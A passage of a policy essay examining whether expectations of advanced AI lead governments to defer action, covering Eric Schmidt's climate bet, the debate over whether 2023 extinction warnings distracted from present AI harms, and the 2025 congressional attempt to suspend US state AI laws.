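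Schmidt proposed postponing less than his critics suggest. According to the official hearing record published by the U.S. Congress, he asked for more wind and solar power as well as more gas and nuclear, and defended subsidies for renewables. In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he wrote that "policymakers cannot afford to wait" before dealing with the social and ethical implications of AGI. He wanted to put off only limits on AI's energy use for the sake of the climate. This is deferral, though the written testimony comes closer to displacement. In its eight pages on AI and energy, he listed extreme weather among the threats to the power grid but never mentioned climate change.

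### What the bet assumes

Together, the talk and the testimony contain an argument with four premises:

- People will miss their climate goals whether or not AI companies use less energy.
- More capable AI will invent ways to cut emissions by more than its data centres add.
- People will put these inventions to use in time to prevent serious harm.
- Limiting AI's energy use would delay the inventions by enough to matter.

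A forecast of a Singularity supports the premise about invention and gives reason to expect inventions sooner. Schmidt told the committee that some people expected human-level AI within three to four years, and that the industry believed superintelligence could arrive within a decade. If these forecasts are right, machines might produce many useful designs by the mid-2030s. But the forecasts don't support the political prediction that governments will miss their climate goals, and they don't show that people will build what the machines design.

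Schmidt's pessimism about politics counts against his optimism about AI, because people who are too badly organised to use the remedies they already have may also fail to use better ones. He complained to the committee that regulators considered twelve years fast for approving a small nuclear reactor. Even a perfect design produced by a superintelligence in 2032 would need approval from the same regulators. Schmidt also complained that new transmission lines took eighteen years on average. Manish Bhatia of the chipmaker Micron described a 300-mile power line that its planners had proposed almost twenty years earlier and still had not begun to build.

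A defender of Schmidt can reply that people need less organisation when the clean option is also the cheap one. David Turk, formerly deputy energy secretary under President Biden, told the committee that renewables and storage would make up 93 per cent of the capacity added to American grids in 2025. Subsidies helped, but many buyers wanted power quickly and cheaply. If AI made clean power cheap enough, even governments that cared nothing for the climate would choose it. This is the best case for the bet, but it sets a high standard, because new plants would have to cost less than running old ones that are already paid for.

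Schmidt's account of AI also suggests that it will bring progress in energy more slowly than in some other fields. In his written testimony he expected the fastest progress in mathematics and programming, where a system can check its results without experiments in the physical world. Mathematics has since progressed much as he predicted. A new battery, by contrast, has to survive years of use, and somebody has to build a factory to make it. Schmidt expected companies to demonstrate fusion power by about 2030 but did not expect it to be abundant until 2040 to 2045. He invests in fusion and chairs a fusion company, so he had no obvious motive to make its arrival sound slow.

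### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* uses Schmidt as an example. It argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. Promoters can excuse any present harm, including emissions, by pointing to the solutions they say AGI will bring. According to the report, people who offered technical fixes in the past at least had to show how their product would solve the problem, but nobody explains how AGI will.

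AI Now also objected that Schmidt had misdescribed the problem. It argued that if people think climate change only needs a "technical silver bullet", they lose sight of the need for political will, international cooperation, and help for those who must rebuild their homes or move. This objection holds even if Schmidt is right about the technology. If fusion power were cheap, a family whose house had been destroyed by a flood would still need money or somewhere to live, and somebody would still have to decide who pays.

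The complaint about vagueness fits the 2024 remark better than the testimony. Schmidt told the committee that Google's engineers had once applied AI to data centres designed by the company's best scientists and made them 15 per cent more efficient. This is a specific mechanism with a measured result, but using ordinary software to improve an existing building is a long way from solving climate change. AI Now cites the hearing as the source of the remark about people not being organised, but press reports place it in the talk six months earlier. The difference matters because the argument Schmidt gave Guthrie does not depend on politics failing.

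AI Now went too far when it suggested that the same logic would make federal funding for science unnecessary. In fact, Schmidt warned the committee that damage to American research would harm the country for the next fifty years. AI Now also cited a survey of members of a leading association of AI researchers, in which 84 per cent of respondents thought the design of today's large models was insufficient for AGI. That judgement looks much weaker after the events of 2026, but AI Now's point about flooded families does not depend on it.

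The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, noted that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and questioned whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify such a bet. If AI solves the problem, investors such as Schmidt will profit and everyone else will benefit too. If it doesn't, much of the loss will fall on people who never agreed to the bet, such as farmers whose land becomes too dry to farm.

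### What data centres use and what AI might save

The strongest reply to the critics is that data centres cause a small share of the world's emissions, and that AI could save more than they add. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That is what 55 one-gigawatt power stations, each about the size of a typical nuclear plant, would produce running nonstop for a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the figure to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

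Schmidt gave much higher figures, telling the committee that the United States alone would need another 90 gigawatts for AI within three to five years. Used around the clock, that is about 790 terawatt-hours a year, whereas the IEA's projection implies an increase of about 515 for the whole world. Data centres do not always draw full power, which may explain part of the gap. The IEA also expects delays in grid connections and equipment shortages to slow growth. If the agency is right, AI's energy needs are less likely to outweigh every other effort, and critics have less reason to worry about them.

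The day after Schmidt testified, the IEA published *Energy and AI*. The report estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, while data centres would cause less than 1.5 per cent of those emissions. On these estimates, AI would prevent more emissions than data centres cause if companies achieved just under a third of the possible savings. The agency warned that the savings were not guaranteed, and even a 5 per cent cut would leave nearly all of the problem unsolved.

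These savings would come from applications that already exist, such as software that runs factories and power grids more efficiently. They are a good reason to use AI but a weak reason to leave its energy use unrestricted, because a government could require new data centres to run on clean power and still get most of the savings. Such a rule might slow the largest training projects. Schmidt could object that those are the most likely to produce a breakthrough, but he would then be relying on the forecast rather than the IEA's figures.

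Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, and Rich Lesser, the global chair of Boston Consulting Group, had made a more modest case for AI in Fortune. Brandt and Lesser (2023) wrote that policies to enable the technology might be among "the most impactful climate actions we can take today" and could help reduce emissions this decade. Google sells AI, so Brandt had an interest in the conclusion. But they do not ask people to put anything off until after AGI, and anyone can check in 2030 whether the reductions happened.

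### Why emissions are a hard case for waiting

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so warming depends roughly on the total they have ever emitted. A late solution therefore does not undo the delay. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year. If it starts now and cuts emissions steadily to zero over twenty years, it will emit 1,000 million tonnes. If it changes nothing for ten years and then adopts an invention that ends its emissions overnight, it will emit the same amount.

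Waiting looks even worse with Schmidt's dates for fusion. A country that waited from 2025 until 2040 would emit 1,500 million tonnes before it began to cut. If it then took ten years to replace its power stations and vehicles at a steady rate, the total would be 2,000 million, twice as much as under the plan that began at once. Schmidt did not recommend doing nothing else in the meantime, so the example does not refute him, but it shows how much AI would have to achieve to make up for delay.

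For the same reason, extra emissions matter even if people will miss the climate goals "anyway". A goal such as net-zero emissions by 2050 is a threshold that politicians chose within a range of outcomes. Missing it by five years does less harm than missing it by twenty-five, and every tonne emitted adds to the harm.

AI might also find a cheap way to take carbon dioxide out of the air. That would make the accumulation partly reversible and greatly strengthen the case for Schmidt's bet. But it would not bring back people who had died in heatwaves or species that had gone extinct in the meantime, so in the model of waiting set out earlier, the harm done by delay is large and grows each year.

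Building quickly can also limit later choices. Schmidt told the committee that the current approach relied mostly on gas plants and renewables, and that energy projects last forty years. A gas plant that opens in 2028 to power a data centre could therefore still be running in 2068. A superintelligence that arrived in 2035 might know how to replace that plant, but people would still have to persuade or compensate its owners, lenders and workers, and the town that taxed it.

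Many of the remedies for emissions from electricity already exist. Schmidt said that renewables with batteries now cost roughly as much as new gas power, and that the energy storage problem "has largely been solved". Scott Peters, a Democrat from California, suggested limiting the natural gas industry's leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. He called this easy and said the industry was open to it. Congress could pass such a rule without waiting for superintelligent AI. Emissions from cement, steel and long-distance flights are harder to cut because the clean methods are still expensive or unproven. Schmidt's hopes for new materials are more relevant there.

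Nordmann cited global warming as a forecast that people had checked before they acted on it. Schmidt accepts that forecast but bets on another, that AI will solve the problem. This second forecast is far less certain, because nobody can yet measure how much a future AI will reduce emissions, while scientists can measure the warming that emissions cause.

### Did the debate close?

The hearing offers some evidence that talk of superintelligence can push climate aside. Julie Fedorchak, a Republican from North Dakota, asked the witnesses whether operators should stop retiring power plants that were still more or less economic. Schmidt said yes. Turk also said yes, but added that the country had other goals, including climate. Fedorchak replied that the answer was "not a yes/but". Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, said the hearing's message was that AI was so important that "we need to waive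 environmental rules". He then asked for the best argument he could give the public for waiving them.

The witnesses answered him with warnings about China rather than with Schmidt's bet. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said that China could use AI to take over much of the world, and Schmidt asked what would happen if the "Einstein" in everyone's pocket were a Chinese one. These legislators were moved by the argument for coming first in a race between countries. The promise that AI would solve the climate problem later made their choice more comfortable, but they might well have made the same choice without it.

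Others on the committee kept arguing. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, objected that the new power would come largely from fossil fuels and that households would pay for equipment serving private data centres. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, warned that Republicans were preparing to repeal tax credits for clean energy. Congress cut short the wind and solar credits that July. Schmidt had told the committee he thought subsidies for renewables were fine, so it would be unfair to blame his argument for that decision.

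Public debate about data centres intensified greatly outside Washington. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 local data-centre measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reported that voters went against data centres on all but one of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Piqua banned them outright. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

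Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures, and puts the overall vote against the industry at 77 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to opinion in the country as a whole, because opponents were more likely to force a vote where they were already strong. But Trapnell also cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

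*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how the industry tried to win these arguments through a network of political groups, which spent millions on the elections with little success. The network's donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock, who opposes the industry's expansion, counts thirteen states with votes on data centres and reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for pauses in construction. If forecasts of superintelligence make people feel that resistance is pointless, they did not have that effect on most of these voters.

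Voters' objections were mostly local. Trapnell lists data centres' water and electricity use, noise, land use and strain on local grids. Mahoney adds air pollution, and traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that had challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, emphasises electricity costs and local control. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that the people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

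Climate change is not on Trapnell's list. Some voters may have had it in mind, but the results do not distinguish people who voted for a ban because they feared for the climate from those who feared for their electricity bills. They also do not show whether voters would accept higher energy prices to reduce emissions. Many were objecting to higher prices, and a national climate policy could raise them.

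Local bans may not reduce emissions either. A ban in Granville would protect residents' water and quiet, but the company could look for a site in another state, where its data centre might run on dirtier power. To reduce emissions overall, Congress would have to decide how much AI companies may emit and what they should pay for it, and voters in November could not settle those questions town by town.

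## The extinction warnings of 2023: do they distract from present harms?

Schmidt asked people to accept more emissions now because AI would be so useful later. In 2023 other prominent figures warned that AI might kill everyone, and critics accused them too of distracting from existing problems.

The first warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. The letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take every job, replace humanity or escape human control. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*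 (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter warning on 30 May. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement aimed to "open up discussion".

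Both organisations supported action on present problems. The letter's proposals included liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks to identify synthetic media, outside auditors, new regulators, and institutions that could cope with economic disruption. The centre wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. Critics therefore could not accuse either organisation of proposing to postpone this work, so they accused them of drawing attention away from present harms.

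### The complaint about attention

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to the letter on 31 March. Its first footnote had cited their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said that companies were already exploiting workers and taking other people's data, that synthetic media was reproducing oppression, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted to hear from immigrants under digital surveillance at borders, workers with trauma from filtering chatbots' output, and artists whose work companies had taken. They also wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold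 them accountable for what their products generate.

Gebru and her colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. That is too harsh, since the institute had asked for liability and had written that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But it had not mentioned discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of the people who label data. The four also called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary, a claim that is harder to defend now that machines have outdone mathematicians. Their complaint about attention does not depend on that claim, because a real danger can also distract people from present harms.

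The complaint grew louder before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, when more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), they objected that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, quotes their view that millions of people were feeling the harms of AI "in the here and now", while the summit focused on speculation about remote ones.

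As Lazar insisted, whether one cause distracts from another is an empirical matter. The critics need to show that present harms got less attention than they would have got without the warnings. People might have stopped worrying about these harms, or parliaments, newsrooms and foundations might have given them less time and money. Researchers have tested the first possibility much better than the second.

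### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 to test how warnings of extinction affect people's other worries. They describe the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Nobody took part twice. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, but this does not make them representative of either country.

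In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate dangers, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

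Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the first study they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question conflated different things, so in the second study they asked separately about *likelihood*, the chance of an outcome within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it happened. In the third study they asked about all three.

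The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which could easily have been chance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by luck.

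The distraction argument is about how the same warnings affected ratings of *present* harms. The figures in brackets are P values after the correction. By convention, researchers treat a result as more than chance if its P value is below 0.05.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
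| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only one that clearly passes the test. People who read about extinction became, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed the threshold. If the fall was real, people still expected bias and job losses but thought they mattered less beside the end of humanity, as the critics would predict.

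The fall did not reappear in the third study. Its estimate and uncorrected P value imply that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. Luck may explain the difference, but the studies also differed in who took part and what they were asked. Half of the people in the second study were British, while everyone in the third was American, and the third asked people to rate every statement instead of one from each category. A small effect in Britain remains possible.

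Whatever they had read, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and rated the present harms as more likely. They gave the two about the same score for impact, which is odd, since extinction would presumably be more significant than a biased hiring program. Many people may have given a high score to anything serious. If so, the impact ratings are poor at detecting a loss of concern.

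In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The experiments support her conclusion and are strong evidence that a frightening story about the future does not make ordinary readers forget what AI is doing now.

### Attention and money after the warnings

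In late 2023, someone who works in AI governance posted an analysis online that looked beyond experiments for evidence of distraction from present harms. The writer admitted to being closer to the people who warn of extinction than to their critics, and considered each piece of evidence weak on its own.

Policy offered some evidence that the warnings had not distracted from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The Bletchley summit was evidence of the opposite, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The writer gave the summit less weight, arguing that an international meeting naturally deals with dangers that cross borders.

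The writer also used Google search data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. For most of the other subjects, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. This method works only if nothing apart from general interest in AI drove both kinds of search. A lawsuit over training data, for instance, could increase searches for copyright in a week when nobody was writing about extinction.

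Prominent critics such as Bender gained followers on Twitter at least as fast after the warnings as before. Their organisations also continued to raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's research institute. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have started considering these before the warnings. The analysis also ended about six months after the second warning, so it could rule out a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms, but not a slow decline.

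The grants were also small compared with the money available to the other side. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. This difference does not show that one cause took money from the other. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics, or kept it.

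### Taking the argument apart

Philosophers have also asked whether the distraction argument holds together. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of it from newspapers, blogs and interviews, and rebuilt it with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they call for self-regulation. It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
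2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the warnings must reject a premise. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and his colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. In their view, executives were prominent because they were already rich and powerful. They added that executives in tobacco and energy had usually played risks down.

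Swoboda and his colleagues also did not find that companies talked only about the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company took it offline, because present harms damage a brand. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that some trade-offs exist. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may not help keep an AI system under human control.

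Their analysis refutes the cruder versions of the argument, in which companies invented the danger to avoid regulation. It is less effective against a critic who says only that time is limited. Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, but legislators had already spent months on it, and the critic objects to the loss of that time. Swoboda and his colleagues relied heavily on the same 2023 online analysis for evidence that attention to present harms had held up, so their paper does not confirm it independently. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

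### The critics' best case

The best version of the complaint comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems and says it takes both present and long-term risks seriously. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to a way of setting priorities that they think can never give present harms enough weight.

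They mean longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. To take invented numbers, suppose a hospital would save 10,000 lives, and ten quadrillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. A research project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would then save ten million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the hospital. With numbers like these, discrimination could get much worse without ever becoming the top priority. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of work could in principle help each other, but not while one side uses a method "designed to override the other".

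This explains how displacement could happen even if the public stayed just as worried about bias. Only a few donors and advisers would need to change their priorities, and they may do so deliberately. But the explanation does not fit everyone who signed the warnings, neither of which appeals to future generations. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Five per cent of the eight billion people now alive is 400 million, which is reason enough for alarm without counting anyone unborn. Loi and his colleagues reply that such figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, not frequencies like those of coin tosses. They are right, but treating the risk as negligible is also a personal judgement.

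AlgorithmWatch has a better argument about what longtermists leave out. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might fail to cooperate against a later catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch considers this as plausible a route to collapse as a misaligned machine, yet people who say they care about collapse give it far less attention. Someone who accepts this argument has a long-term reason to work on present harms. AlgorithmWatch's own programme follows from the argument and includes assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights and testing whether chatbots mislead voters.

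Loi and his colleagues have weaker evidence of influence. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also paid for a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access, but not that Heinrich dropped any subject because of it. Loi and his colleagues also argue that extinction warnings suit companies because they threaten no one's profits. But the halt proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped the companies' most important work and cost them a great deal.

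In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how the warnings reached government. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's phrase about the risk of extinction. A year later Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The centre also helped to draft the California bill that Newsom vetoed, which would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm.

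The three researchers argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so any attention they give to one future is taken from another future or from a present problem. This must be true of the hours in a working day, but the time need not be taken from present harms from AI. A minister who spends an afternoon on extinction might otherwise have spent it on farm subsidies. The researchers also write that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to move the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policy, but Andreessen is a poor example, because he has been among the fiercest opponents of slowing AI down.

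Most of their paper reviews 81 academic articles on existential risk. They found that almost none discussed the chips, energy, ownership or politics that any dangerous AI would depend on. This is good evidence that the field has neglected the companies that own the machines, but the review did not measure whether anyone else neglected them as a result.

### Opinions and agendas

Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion about distraction on participants' ratings, not on the rankings included in the first two studies. Rankings force a choice, but a participant can raise the ratings for extinction and bias at the same time. A front page, a committee's calendar and a foundation's budget have fixed limits, so giving more to one issue leaves less for others.

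Their control group also wasn't free of the warnings. By February 2024 Americans had lived through almost a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not the effect of the campaign. The subjects were also members of the public, whereas the critics were mostly worried about ministers, editors and donors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

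Arvind Narayanan, one of the computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, thinks the institutional version of the distraction claim has failed too. After Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In his view, campaigners on safety and on present harms had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His change of mind carries some weight because he had no stake in defending the warnings, but it is one observer's impression.

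Counting hearings or articles would not by itself show whether the warnings distracted from present harms. Suppose a committee held ten hearings on AI before the warnings, eight of them on present harms. Afterwards it held twenty, ten of them on present harms. Present harms gained two hearings, but their share fell from 80 to 50 per cent. If the committee would have held only eight hearings on present harms without the warnings, the warnings added two. If ChatGPT alone would have led it to hold sixteen, the warnings displaced six.

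A study of displacement therefore needs an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings. Researchers could code speeches, articles and grants week by week from well before March 2023, and compare countries where the press covered the warnings heavily with similar countries where it did not. Both groups would have had ChatGPT, so a gap that opened between them after the letter would be better evidence than a trend in either. Researchers could also brief a randomly chosen group of editors or grant officers on extinction, then ask both the briefed and the unbriefed to divide a fixed budget among AI problems. The best evidence might be minutes of meetings, if they showed a committee dropping a hearing on surveillance to make room for one on superintelligence.

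### Parliaments, newsrooms and campaigns since 2023

No study here meets that standard, but several offer partial evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which supports the critics' complaint about who gets heard. The topics give the critics less support, because one hearing dealt with the future of journalism and another with deepfakes in elections. Leach argues that participants used shared stories about technology to make some forms of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. Such stories would close debate even without a fear of extinction.

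News coverage does not seem to have neglected present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared reporting on AI risks across countries and found that news outlets tended to emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks, though the emphasis varied by country. This comparison cannot show whether outlets would have covered these risks even more without the warnings.

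Warnings can have a much larger effect in person than in a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody impeded its development, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and 96 per cent of those who answered afterwards thought the risk should be a global priority. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and the results concern existential risk, not bias or jobs. Still, they suggest that the effect of reading five headlines is a poor guide to the effect of what a minister hears at a summit.

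Warning of extinction appears to be a poor way to mobilise the wider public. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act. The centre wants campaigners to use those concerns to build support for regulation. If they take its advice, those who fear extinction will spend more time talking about present harms.

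Some of those who issued the warnings have since taken up present harms too. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter calling for laws against both present harms and emerging threats. In March 2026 the institute published a declaration against replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. These concerns are close to those Gebru and her colleagues had asked it to discuss three years earlier.

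The largest body of evidence comes from parliaments. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Over that period, members gave more attention both to AI and to its effects on work, one of the main present concerns, although speeches about AI and work still made up less than 1 per cent of the total in 2026. But the speeches begin in the year of the warnings, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with, and the increase might have been larger without the warnings.

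When politicians discussed what to do about AI and work, 55.2 per cent of the responses Chueri and Törnberg identified were about investment and helping businesses to adopt AI. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, and training 20.6 per cent. Compensation, which includes unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and a basic income, made up 2.3 per cent. Even in debates about AI and work, politicians rarely discussed what a clerk would live on after losing her job to software.

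## The attempt to suspend US state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Republicans in the US Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI. Its effect on present rules is easier to see than that of the 2023 warnings, since nobody can say exactly what those displaced. The dispute over the ban helps test whether belief in a coming transition makes governments wait, because bills, votes and orders leave a written record and some of those involved thought transformative AI was only a few years away.

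### Ten years without enforcement

The moratorium was a single subsection of *HR 1*, a huge budget bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce for ten years after the bill became law, until 2035. State legislatures could still have passed such laws during that time.

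The definitions covered much more than advanced AI, and the text mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. They defined an automated decision system as any process derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. This includes software that ranks job applicants or rates prospective tenants.

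The exceptions were narrow. States could still have enforced provisions that carried criminal penalties, and laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, as long as those laws imposed no substantive requirements specific to AI. The bill's list of such requirements included documentation, civil liability and taxation, so no exception would have covered a state tax on AI systems to support people who had lost their jobs to them. A general law against fraud might have survived because it does not regulate AI in particular, but courts would have had to decide which laws counted as general.

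The same section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI. It did not replace the state rules it suspended with federal ones. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* described the aim as a uniform federal framework. Congress could have written one at any time during the ten years, but the bill did not require it to.

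The moratorium would have postponed decisions until a fixed date, not until after a transition, but for anyone who expected the transition before 2035, the result would have been much the same. On Kurzweil's timetable, the states would have regained their powers six years after machines reached human-level intelligence.

### How the Senate removed it

The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Senate's first version tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported. Ted Cruz of Texas, who championed the measure, then negotiated with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee over shortening the moratorium to five years.

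Blackburn backed out of the compromise, saying that it could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online (MeriTalk, *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. President Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*).

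The vote makes opposition look more widespread than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the measure once the deal had collapsed. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the defeat to a handful of Republican dissenters, whose votes were enough because the Republican majority was slim and the Democrats were united. The moratorium lacked a majority, but it is unclear from the vote how many of the 99 senators objected to the idea.

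### The arguments on each side

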